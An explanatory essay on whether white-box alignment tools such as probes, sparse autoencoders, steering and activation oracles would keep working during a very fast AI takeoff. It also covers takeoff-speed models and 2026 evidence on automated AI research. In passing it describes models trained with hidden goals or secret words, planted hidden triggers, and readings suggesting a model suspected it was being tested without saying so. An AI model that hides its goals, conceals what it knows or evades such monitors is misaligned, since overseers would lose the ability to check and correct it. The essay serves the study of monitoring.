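# Would white-box alignment methods still work in a very fast AI takeoff?

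## What are white-box alignment methods, and what counts as a very fast takeoff?

White-box alignment methods use the inside of an AI model, meaning its stored numbers and the computations it performs with them, to make the model behave as its developers intend or to check whether it does. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down before it answers. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text, and their developers hold a complete copy of the stored numbers. Whether that access would still be useful if AI capabilities rose abruptly, over a few weeks or between one model and the next, depends on the kind of access and the kind of abrupt rise, and people discussing the question have meant different things by both.

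### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network's weights are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them or more, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. Developers design the training process that produces the weights, but they don't write these algorithms.

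The core of that process is gradient descent. Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the weight starts at 1, so the model outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as the weight changes. Here it is −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight by a small step, such as 0.05 times 16, which takes it from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it towards 3, where the error is zero. In a real model, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights together, for any measure of performance that the developers can write down. Backpropagation needs the exact value of every weight and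 activation involved, but nobody has to know what any of them means.

### Two senses of "white-box"

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) makes a "white box" argument for optimism about alignment. Belrose argues that artificial networks are white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals". A developer can compute which change to the weights would push behaviour in a wanted direction, and then make it. Nobody can do this to a child or a dog. Brains are black boxes because nobody can record most of what their neurons are doing, so parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Quintin Pope and Belrose repeated the argument later that year in the essay "AI is easy to control".

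Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, skimmed the essay and wrote a short response. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) objects that having a model's weights is far from understanding how they work, and that the slow progress of interpretability undermines the essay's optimism. Interpretability research explains what a model's weights and activations represent and how they produce its behaviour, and its "mechanistic" branch, or "mech interp", looks for the underlying mechanisms. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which was about optimisation and had "~nothing to do with mech interp". Pope's claim was that a procedure that can use gradients controls a system better than one that can only influence it from outside, even if the person running the procedure has no idea how the system works.

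Soares had skimmed, but the misreading was easy to make because Belrose's earlier piece had said that people can "analyze and manipulate" these programs however they like at essentially no cost. Manipulating a network by gradient descent is easy, at least compared with neurosurgery, but analysing one takes a research programme if it means finding out why the network does what it does.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was tired of the argument over words and asked everyone to drop both "black box" and "white box" and state the facts directly. Byrnes gave two facts that he thought all sides could accept. First, if a language model reliably writes "apple" after a certain prompt, satisfactorily explaining why it does not write "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain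 the fault quickly. Second, anyone who trains a language model can look at any of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which no one can do with even a mouse's brain. Byrnes did not think either fact alone was enough to make someone optimistic or pessimistic.

White-box access can mean access for training, which is what Pope and Belrose had in mind, or access for understanding, which is how Soares took the term. Both require having the same model files. Access for training is complete as soon as a model exists, however suddenly it arrived, but it is uncertain whether the behaviour that training produces will hold up in situations unlike those in the training. Access for understanding is more affected by speed because it depends on research, which takes time. Some techniques use both, such as including an interpretability tool's output in the training objective.

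### The main tools for looking inside

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to understanding a neural network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts and try to determine what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as dishonesty, and look for what corresponds to it in the network.

The standard concept-based tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a verdict on one property: whether a statement is a lie, say, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. In its plainest form, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic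 regression at a single layer and token, the probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that the probe has learned, and b is one further learned number. The expression w · h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the text. (Some papers, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) among them, first squeeze the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. That changes the units of the threshold and leaves the ranking of the texts alone.)

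Suppose a model had only three activations per token, the probe had learned w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, and the monitor flagged any score above 0. A lie that produces the activations (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) scores 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.0, so the monitor flags it. An honest statement that produces (0.5, 1.0, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and passes. As probabilities, the two scores are about 0.88 and 0.31. With a threshold of 2.5 the monitor would miss the lie, and with a threshold of −1 it would flag the honest statement too.

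To find w and b, researchers run texts with known labels through the model, record the activations, and choose the values that make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Faults in the labels therefore carry over to the probe. Probes also detect correlations rather than causes, so they pick up anything that goes along with the label, whether or not the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the open problems. The main advantage of probes is that the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work on detecting cyber-misuse informed the probes that Google now runs on live versions of its Gemini model. Their linear probe averages w · h over all the tokens of a prompt. Other probes are more complex. The largest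 one in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) that reads six layers at once.

Sparse autoencoders are a reverse-engineering method, and researchers can use them without choosing a concept to look for first. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading a network neuron by neuron explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For example, the activations for the lie above, (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), equal 1.0 × (1, 0, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, 1, 0). If the dictionary has twenty directions, the other eighteen are at zero on this input. Researchers then read the texts on which (1, 0, 1) is most active and try to name it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early demonstration on a one-layer network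 in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* series in October 2023, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes the method as valuable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who disputes the method's premise and argues that most neurons in large modern models do have one central concept.

Steering changes a model's activations as well as reading them. Researchers pick a direction v and add some multiple α of it to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The weights do not change. One natural choice of v is the difference between the activations on lies and on honest statements, which is (1.0, −0.5, 0.6) in the running example. Subtracting half of v from the lie's activations gives (1.0, 0.75, 0.7) and lowers the probe score from 2.0 to 0.6. Researchers would still have to check the model's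 output to see whether it then tells the truth. Steering can be used to control a model or to test whether a direction has any effect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions the first use, with the aim of making a model more careful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used steering as a test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their readings suggested that, partway through a rhyming couplet, Claude Opus 4.6's activations already encoded "rabbit" as the last word. When they added a direction meant to replace the rabbit with a mouse, the rhyme changed about half the time.

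Those readings came from an activation-to-text method, a tool that translates activations into words. The oldest and simplest such method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate layer to show only a guess at the next token. An activation oracle instead answers plain-English questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to accept another model's activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, together with a question. In one of their tests, the oracle had to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is itself a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. It learns from questions with known answers, which are available only where researchers already know something about what the activations contain.

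Natural language autoencoders, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, do not need known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates h from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the estimate, so a description scores well if it contains enough information to recover h. This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In practice, descriptions stay in English because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries of text and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far. Descriptions also sometimes include invented details. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives the example of a white jacket that appeared in a description but nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers say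 they read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation before they trust a finding. They have used the tool in audits, planned investigations of one model for misaligned goals or behaviour before its wider use.

### Speed and step size

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly the level of human researchers to far beyond it, and a very fast takeoff is one that lasts months, weeks or less. People often use the phrase to also imply large jumps in capability from one model to the next. Belrose, for example, describes a fast takeoff as one in which AIs become more capable "rapidly and discontinuously", and contrasts it with a slow one, where each system is only modestly stronger than the last and developers can use the well-tested previous generation to help align the next. A discontinuous jump is a large gap in capability between a model and its successor,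 however much time passes between the two.

Two hypothetical laboratories illustrate the difference between fast progress and discontinuous progress. The first has automated most of its research and produces a new model every two days for two months, each 20% better than the last on some agreed scale. No single step looks dramatic, and tools fitted to Monday's model only have to work on a slightly different model on Wednesday. After thirty steps, the gain is 1.2 to the thirtieth power, or about 237-fold. This is a very fast takeoff with no discontinuous jump.

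The second laboratory produces nothing new for three years. Its staff examine the one model they have with every tool available and at their leisure. Then a single training run, using a new method, yields a model 237 times better on the same scale. The total gain is the same and took eighteen times as long, but all of it sits in one step, and no model of intermediate ability ever existed to practise on. (Someone who started the clock at the beginning of the final training run would call this fast as well, which is a good reason to say which clock one is using.)

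Staff at the first laboratory can always compare a new model with a very similar one they studied two days earlier, but they have only two days to study each model. Staff at the second have had plenty of time but have no similar model for comparison. A real takeoff could combine both difficulties. Soares's "sharp left turn", in which capabilities extend to many new domains at once and alignment does not, is mainly a claim about the size of the step. The size of a step depends partly on how often anyone looks, because training passes through many intermediate versions, and a change that seems abrupt between two releases may seem smooth to a developer who examined the versions in between.

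### Four things "generalise" can mean

In machine learning, "generalise" usually refers to new inputs to the same model. Failures of this kind are fairly common. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the model was the same. When the model changes too, asking whether a white-box method generalises could mean any of four things, and we can tell them apart using just the three-number probe.

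*Tool transfer* means that the fitted tool works on the new model unchanged. Suppose the new model carries the same information as the old one but with the first two activations swapped, so that the lie now produces (0.5, 1.5, 1.0) and the honest statement (1.0, 0.5, 0.4). The old probe scores the lie at −1.0 and the honest statement at 0.7, so it gets both wrong. If the new model has four activations per token instead of three, the old probe can't be applied at all. Tool transfer is therefore a realistic hope mainly between closely related models, such as a model and a version of it with some extra training.

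*Recipe transfer* means that the same procedure works after researchers retrain the tool on the new model. This is easy in the swapped case, where refitting on the same labelled statements gives w = (−1, 2, 0.5) and returns the scores to 2.0 and −0.8. Oracles and natural language autoencoders need recipe transfer because each starts as a copy of the model it will read. A probe needs texts whose labels are correct for any model. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 163,016 such transcripts from what they call contextual falsehoods, in which the assistant contradicts something already established in the conversation, so the label depends on the text and not on the model being studied.

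*Evidence transfer* means that the reasons for trusting the tool on the old model still apply to the new one. A refitted probe may do well on every labelled example and still misread the cases that matter, because people can label only what they can check. Checking requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what the model is really doing. For example, a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it has one, and people cannot determine that from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues used models trained to have particular hidden goals, so they knew the answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem when their readings suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they made the test material more realistic and confirmed that the tool then reported less of it.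 Both approaches are sensible, but they provide direct evidence only about the models studied, and researchers would have to infer that the results hold for a far more capable model. Even the contextual labels assume that a competent model accepts what the conversation plainly establishes, which a model might not do if it thought the conversation was a staged test.

*Timeliness* means that people, or AI systems working for them, can refit the tool, check it and act on what it shows by the time they need the result. A simple probe takes little time to refit once the labelled texts exist. A natural language autoencoder requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, and working out what an unexpected reading means could take longer than refitting either tool. At the laboratory with a new model every two days, a recipe might transfer perfectly but take too long to apply. The laboratory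 that waited three years has its recipes ready, so it is more likely to lack evidence than time.

The same four terms apply to access for training, where the fitted tool is the disposition that earlier training left in the weights. Tool transfer means that this disposition survives further training that makes the model much more capable. Recipe transfer means that the same training procedure, run again on the stronger model, aligns it again. Evidence transfer means that good behaviour in tests before a jump helps predict behaviour after it. Timeliness seems the smallest concern here, since developers can run gradient descent on a model as soon as they have it, although someone must still decide what to train for and find out whether the training worked.

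## How could capabilities rise abruptly, and how fast are they rising now?

Capabilities could rise abruptly if AI systems take over AI research, if someone finds a new learning algorithm or architecture, or if a single training run crosses some threshold. These routes can combine. For example, automated researchers might well find the new algorithm. But each route changes something different inside a model, so the route determines which white-box tools are at risk.

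### What each route changes inside a model

Automated AI research is an old idea. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", a passage quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a modern version, in which AI systems handle the whole development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing new models, and each model speeds up work on the next.

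Such systems could change a model's architecture, training methods, data or scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep notes. New scaffolding doesn't change the weights, so an existing probe can still be used, although the model's inputs may be longer and stranger than those the probe was fitted on. New data and training methods produce new weights in a familiar architecture. Researchers would then have to refit their tools, but the existing methods for doing so should mostly work. They would mainly be short of time, as at the hypothetical laboratory with a new model every two days.

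A new learning algorithm or architecture is a bigger threat to the recipes themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives two past examples, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. It says such ideas arrive years apart. This kind of change can alter which activations exist and where a given piece of information is found. Developers would still have full access, and some recipes might carry over, as linear probes did, which predate the Transformer by a year. A tool that depends on more details of the network, such as an activation oracle, might need rebuilding, and a system that kept learning during use would have no fixed weights to study.

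Of the ways capabilities could rise abruptly, a single training run that crosses a threshold changes the least for white-box methods. The architecture and training procedure are familiar, possibly at a larger size, and refitting the methods to the new model works as before. But the model may have skills that no earlier model had, and it may behave well in tests for different reasons. The main risk is therefore that evidence from earlier models won't transfer to the new one.

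Recent jumps of this sort have been modest. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as above the company's long-run capability trend. The group corrects for this when estimating how fast AI is speeding up coding, which lengthens one doubling time from about two months to about three and a half. Those figures imply that the model arrived roughly half a year ahead of trend, a noticeable jump but far smaller than the 237-fold leap of the hypothetical laboratory that waited three years. The update also mentions a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning gains that companies had not yet made from the first stage of training, which could produce more progress above trend in 2026.

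### When automated research feeds on itself

Replacing human researchers with AI would make research faster, but research might not keep accelerating after that. Whether it does depends largely on a ratio usually called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is the capability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. If new ideas quickly become harder to find, r is low.

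Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so effort accumulates at twice the old rate. If r is exactly 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much effort as the last one, and it takes the same time. More generally,

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

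Progress accelerates if this fraction is below 1, which happens when r is above 1. The following figures assume that the first doubling takes six months and that nothing else slows progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
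| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 20 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | about 15 months |

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes the same dividing line. Growth could become hyperbolic if r is above 1, but gradually slows if r is below 1, even if investment continues. An r above 1 isn't enough for a very fast takeoff, because the starting speed matters as much. Even with r at 3.6, the first doubling takes six of the fifteen months. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings at an r of 1.2 would take a little over six months.

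Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 at the point where AI takes over the research, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives separate ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which also fall on both sides of 1.

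The AI Futures Project approaches the question through research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its December 2025 model, with median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. That is close to the table's row for an r of 0.8, although the two quantities are defined slightly differently. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. By August 2026, one of the model's developers had raised the assumed rate at which taste improves, after early results from a new evaluation.

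All these numbers rest on thin data. Estimating r requires measuring how much effort went into a field and how much efficiency improved, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that both measures are very imperfect. One reader of Davidson and Houlden complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't favour a slow takeoff, because poor estimates make it as hard to rule out an r well above 1 as one well below it.

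### What could hold the feedback back

The best-known objection concerns computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million brilliant AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper, examines the objection with a formula that economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights on computing power C and research labour L, it is

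$$\text{pace} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where ρ describes how easily one input can stand in for the other. If ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace levels off. With ρ at −0.2 and both inputs set to 1 today, the ceiling is 2 to the fifth power, or 32 times the present pace, in line with the figure of about 30 that Forethought gives. At that ceiling, a year of progress at today's rate would take about twelve days. With ρ at −1, however, unlimited AI labour would only double the pace. So the objection could be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on a number that nobody has measured for AI research at anything like these levels of labour.

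Adding researchers also has diminishing returns because they can duplicate each other's work. The economist Phil Trammell points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams doing the same work produce only one set of ideas. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that models of technological progress have left out the ability to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a forum post on the same argument, explains that the usual growth explosion still occurs if this ability improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags far enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. AI systems that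 share memory and work at the same speed might coordinate better than people do, but on this argument, having many of them would not guarantee an explosion.

Training time can also slow takeoff, because a better algorithm has no effect until someone uses it in a training run. Until this year, the AI Futures Project's model let such improvements take effect immediately. The August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* simulates training runs explicitly, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Slower retraining gives researchers more time to apply white-box methods to each model, but new ideas accumulate during a training run and the next run can adopt them all. Capabilities could therefore rise in fewer, larger jumps.

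### What AI companies are measuring in 2026

AI has taken over more of the coding in AI research than of the other work. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

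The evidence on research is more mixed. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But people had set the goal and the measure of success. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

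Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck, which gets worse as more code is written. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. The company nonetheless thinks it is probably heading for a future of compounding gains in which people still set the direction. If AI systems began to build their successors without people, it expects the pace to depend on the supply of computing power and on discoveries that make better use of it.

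The length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 50% reliability, as measured by the evaluation group METR, now doubles roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. This speedup could come from AI helping with AI research, but companies also greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning from 2024, which would speed up the trend even without AI's help.

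Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were being automated. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Staff delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

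A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement explained the faster pace of model development and the gains in performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He was speaking after the release of further Gemini models, so some of the difference from the earlier statement may reflect real change. The two statements also use different standards, because AI can help a great deal with many tasks before it detectably speeds up the whole process.

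The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it includes numbers, but those numbers are weak evidence against feedback. The index rose about 30% faster after April, and a few months of data could easily be too little to distinguish an early acceleration from noise. The report's judgement also drew on a survey of only 12 senior leaders and specialists. Any feedback at Google was probably still small in the autumn of 2026. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, similarly concludes that evidence from the field as a whole supports rapid progress towards automation, but that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood.

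### Why forecasters disagree about the length of takeoff

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts of AI progress and found most of them too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that median forecasts for 2025 alone were mostly close to the year-end results. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were further off on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, judges that AI 2027, its 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff, was too fast, with real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. This record is a reason to distrust slow forecasts of the next year or two, but it provides little evidence about takeoff itself, because forecasts of takeoff can't be scored yet.

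Even the date when a takeoff would start is uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts near-complete automation of AI research about six years away. It also criticises the AI Futures Project's earlier method, in which changing one uncertain parameter could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The August update relies more on how much AI speeds up programmers. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, gives full automation of coding a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Progress at 75% of AI 2027's pace would bring it by mid-2027. Specialists at leading laboratories, interviewed for a Gladstone AI report that iXBT cites, expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

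In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. The new treatment of training runs tends to lengthen the model's takeoffs, but Lifland still adjusts its output towards faster takeoffs because it leaves out the automation of chip design and production. Halstead sets a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of the simulations, to represent delays the model may have missed, and also caps many of the longest takeoffs.

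Some of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over what to measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra notes that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, and that people with the shortest timelines often mean something milder by AGI. Measuring from that earlier point makes the same takeoff look longer. Cotra prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists.

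On the fast view, AI research done by software alone leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, and laboratories and factories change little until the takeoff is over. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI must also include chips, robots and everything else that AI depends on, so takeoff takes years and leaves visible signs along the way. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of catastrophic risk expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would speed research up only modestly or just keep it at its present pace. People studying models from the inside would get much less warning of a software-only takeoff, which could finish before the outside world showed much evidence that it had begun.

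*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* is at the slow end of the range. It argues that present methods may soon produce AI that can learn any job, but only slowly, and that such systems might have little advantage over people in inventing something better. There might then be nothing substantively new until 2040–2050, when an AI-driven industrial expansion would speed up research. But the essay also allows that someone could at any time invent an efficient way of learning, which would scale very quickly on existing computing power.

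## Do tools that read a model's internals keep working on larger and newer models?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that researchers can now make sense of most individual neurons in large language models. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. Cammarata treats positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can respond to different things. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

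Most of the field had believed something close to the opposite, partly because of Cammarata's own earlier work. On the standard view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. A 2020 paper he co-wrote gave the example of a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks this neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

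Cammarata found similar cases in language models. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found more "pr" words. Another neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He calls this branching recursive generalisation.

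### Better tools or larger models?

The essay's figures invite the conclusion that models become easier to read as they grow. They support a weaker one.

| Model | When Cammarata examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | interpreted 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | about 70% of 500 sampled neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | about 90% of neuron poles have one main job |

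The first two rows concern the same model, so model size can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Better tools explain some of it, since Cammarata now works alongside modern AI systems. The standard also changed, because saying that a neuron has one main meaning is different from having interpreted it. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

That leaves a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two models in 2026. A random sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of about four points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance if Cammarata judged both models in the same way. But besides having twenty times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-32B is six years newer, has a different architecture and learned from far more text. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Cammarata blames the earlier pessimism on several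 things, including primitive tools, bad architectures and models too small to learn well. We can't tell from his figures how much each contributed.

Cammarata has a reason to expect larger models to be easier to read. He thinks they learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. One of his examples is a neuron that tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He also expects each explained neuron to narrow down the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. The results for Kimi K3 only partly fit this expectation because they are similar rather than better, although a figure of 90% leaves little room for improvement. The most important finding for a takeoff is that a far larger model was apparently no harder to read.

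Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its example neurons still seem to have more than one meaning.

This is a serious problem because people are good at finding a common thread in almost any list. Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that Italy manufactures all of them, which a reader could take as an insight or a warning. An explanation deserves more trust if it also predicts how the neuron will respond to inputs it hasn't been shown. The pointed-shape account does fairly well because it covers the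 pool table and excludes the snail. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape.

Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so a label for every neuron would still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Many neurons would also lack a complete label, because each neuron has two poles and 3% of the poles in a million neurons is 60,000.

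Other research gives Cammarata partial support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the components of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons directly to trace how a model reaches its outputs. Sparse means that few are active at once, which makes tracing easier but doesn't establish that each has a single meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the assumption that a neuron can have several meanings, and uses AI agents to separate them into clusters. Before a refinement step, it found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata could reply that the models it studied, which have between 2 and 8 billion weights, are too small. He could also reply that five related clusters are variations on one main meaning, in which case the disagreement is mostly about how to count meanings.

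Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a language model has other parts to explain. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes the layers that contain these neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable. He expects researchers to need different tools for attention, which moves information between tokens, and for the stream of activations that connects the layers.

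### Tool transfer: moving a fitted tool to another model

Neuron labels apply only to the model they were made for, and the same is usually true of probes and steering directions. But researchers can sometimes learn a translation from one model's arrangement of activations to another's. In the earlier example, the new model's first two activations were swapped. A translation that swaps them back turns the lie's activations from (0.5, 1.5, 1.0) into (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), and the old probe again gives the correct score of 2.0.

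In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues trained mappings between the activations of pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and used them to transfer steering directions from one model to the other. Directions for refusing harmful requests and for removing a planted hidden trigger changed the second model's behaviour as expected, even when they came from a smaller model.

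Someone with enough of the new model's activations to learn a mapping from the old model could often refit the tool instead. A mapping is most useful when there are too few labeled examples to refit. For example, researchers might plant a hidden goal in a small model, find a direction for hidden goals there, and want to look for the same thing in a model whose goals they don't know. But a mapping learned from ordinary text may be accurate on ordinary text and wrong about a rare concept like hidden goals.

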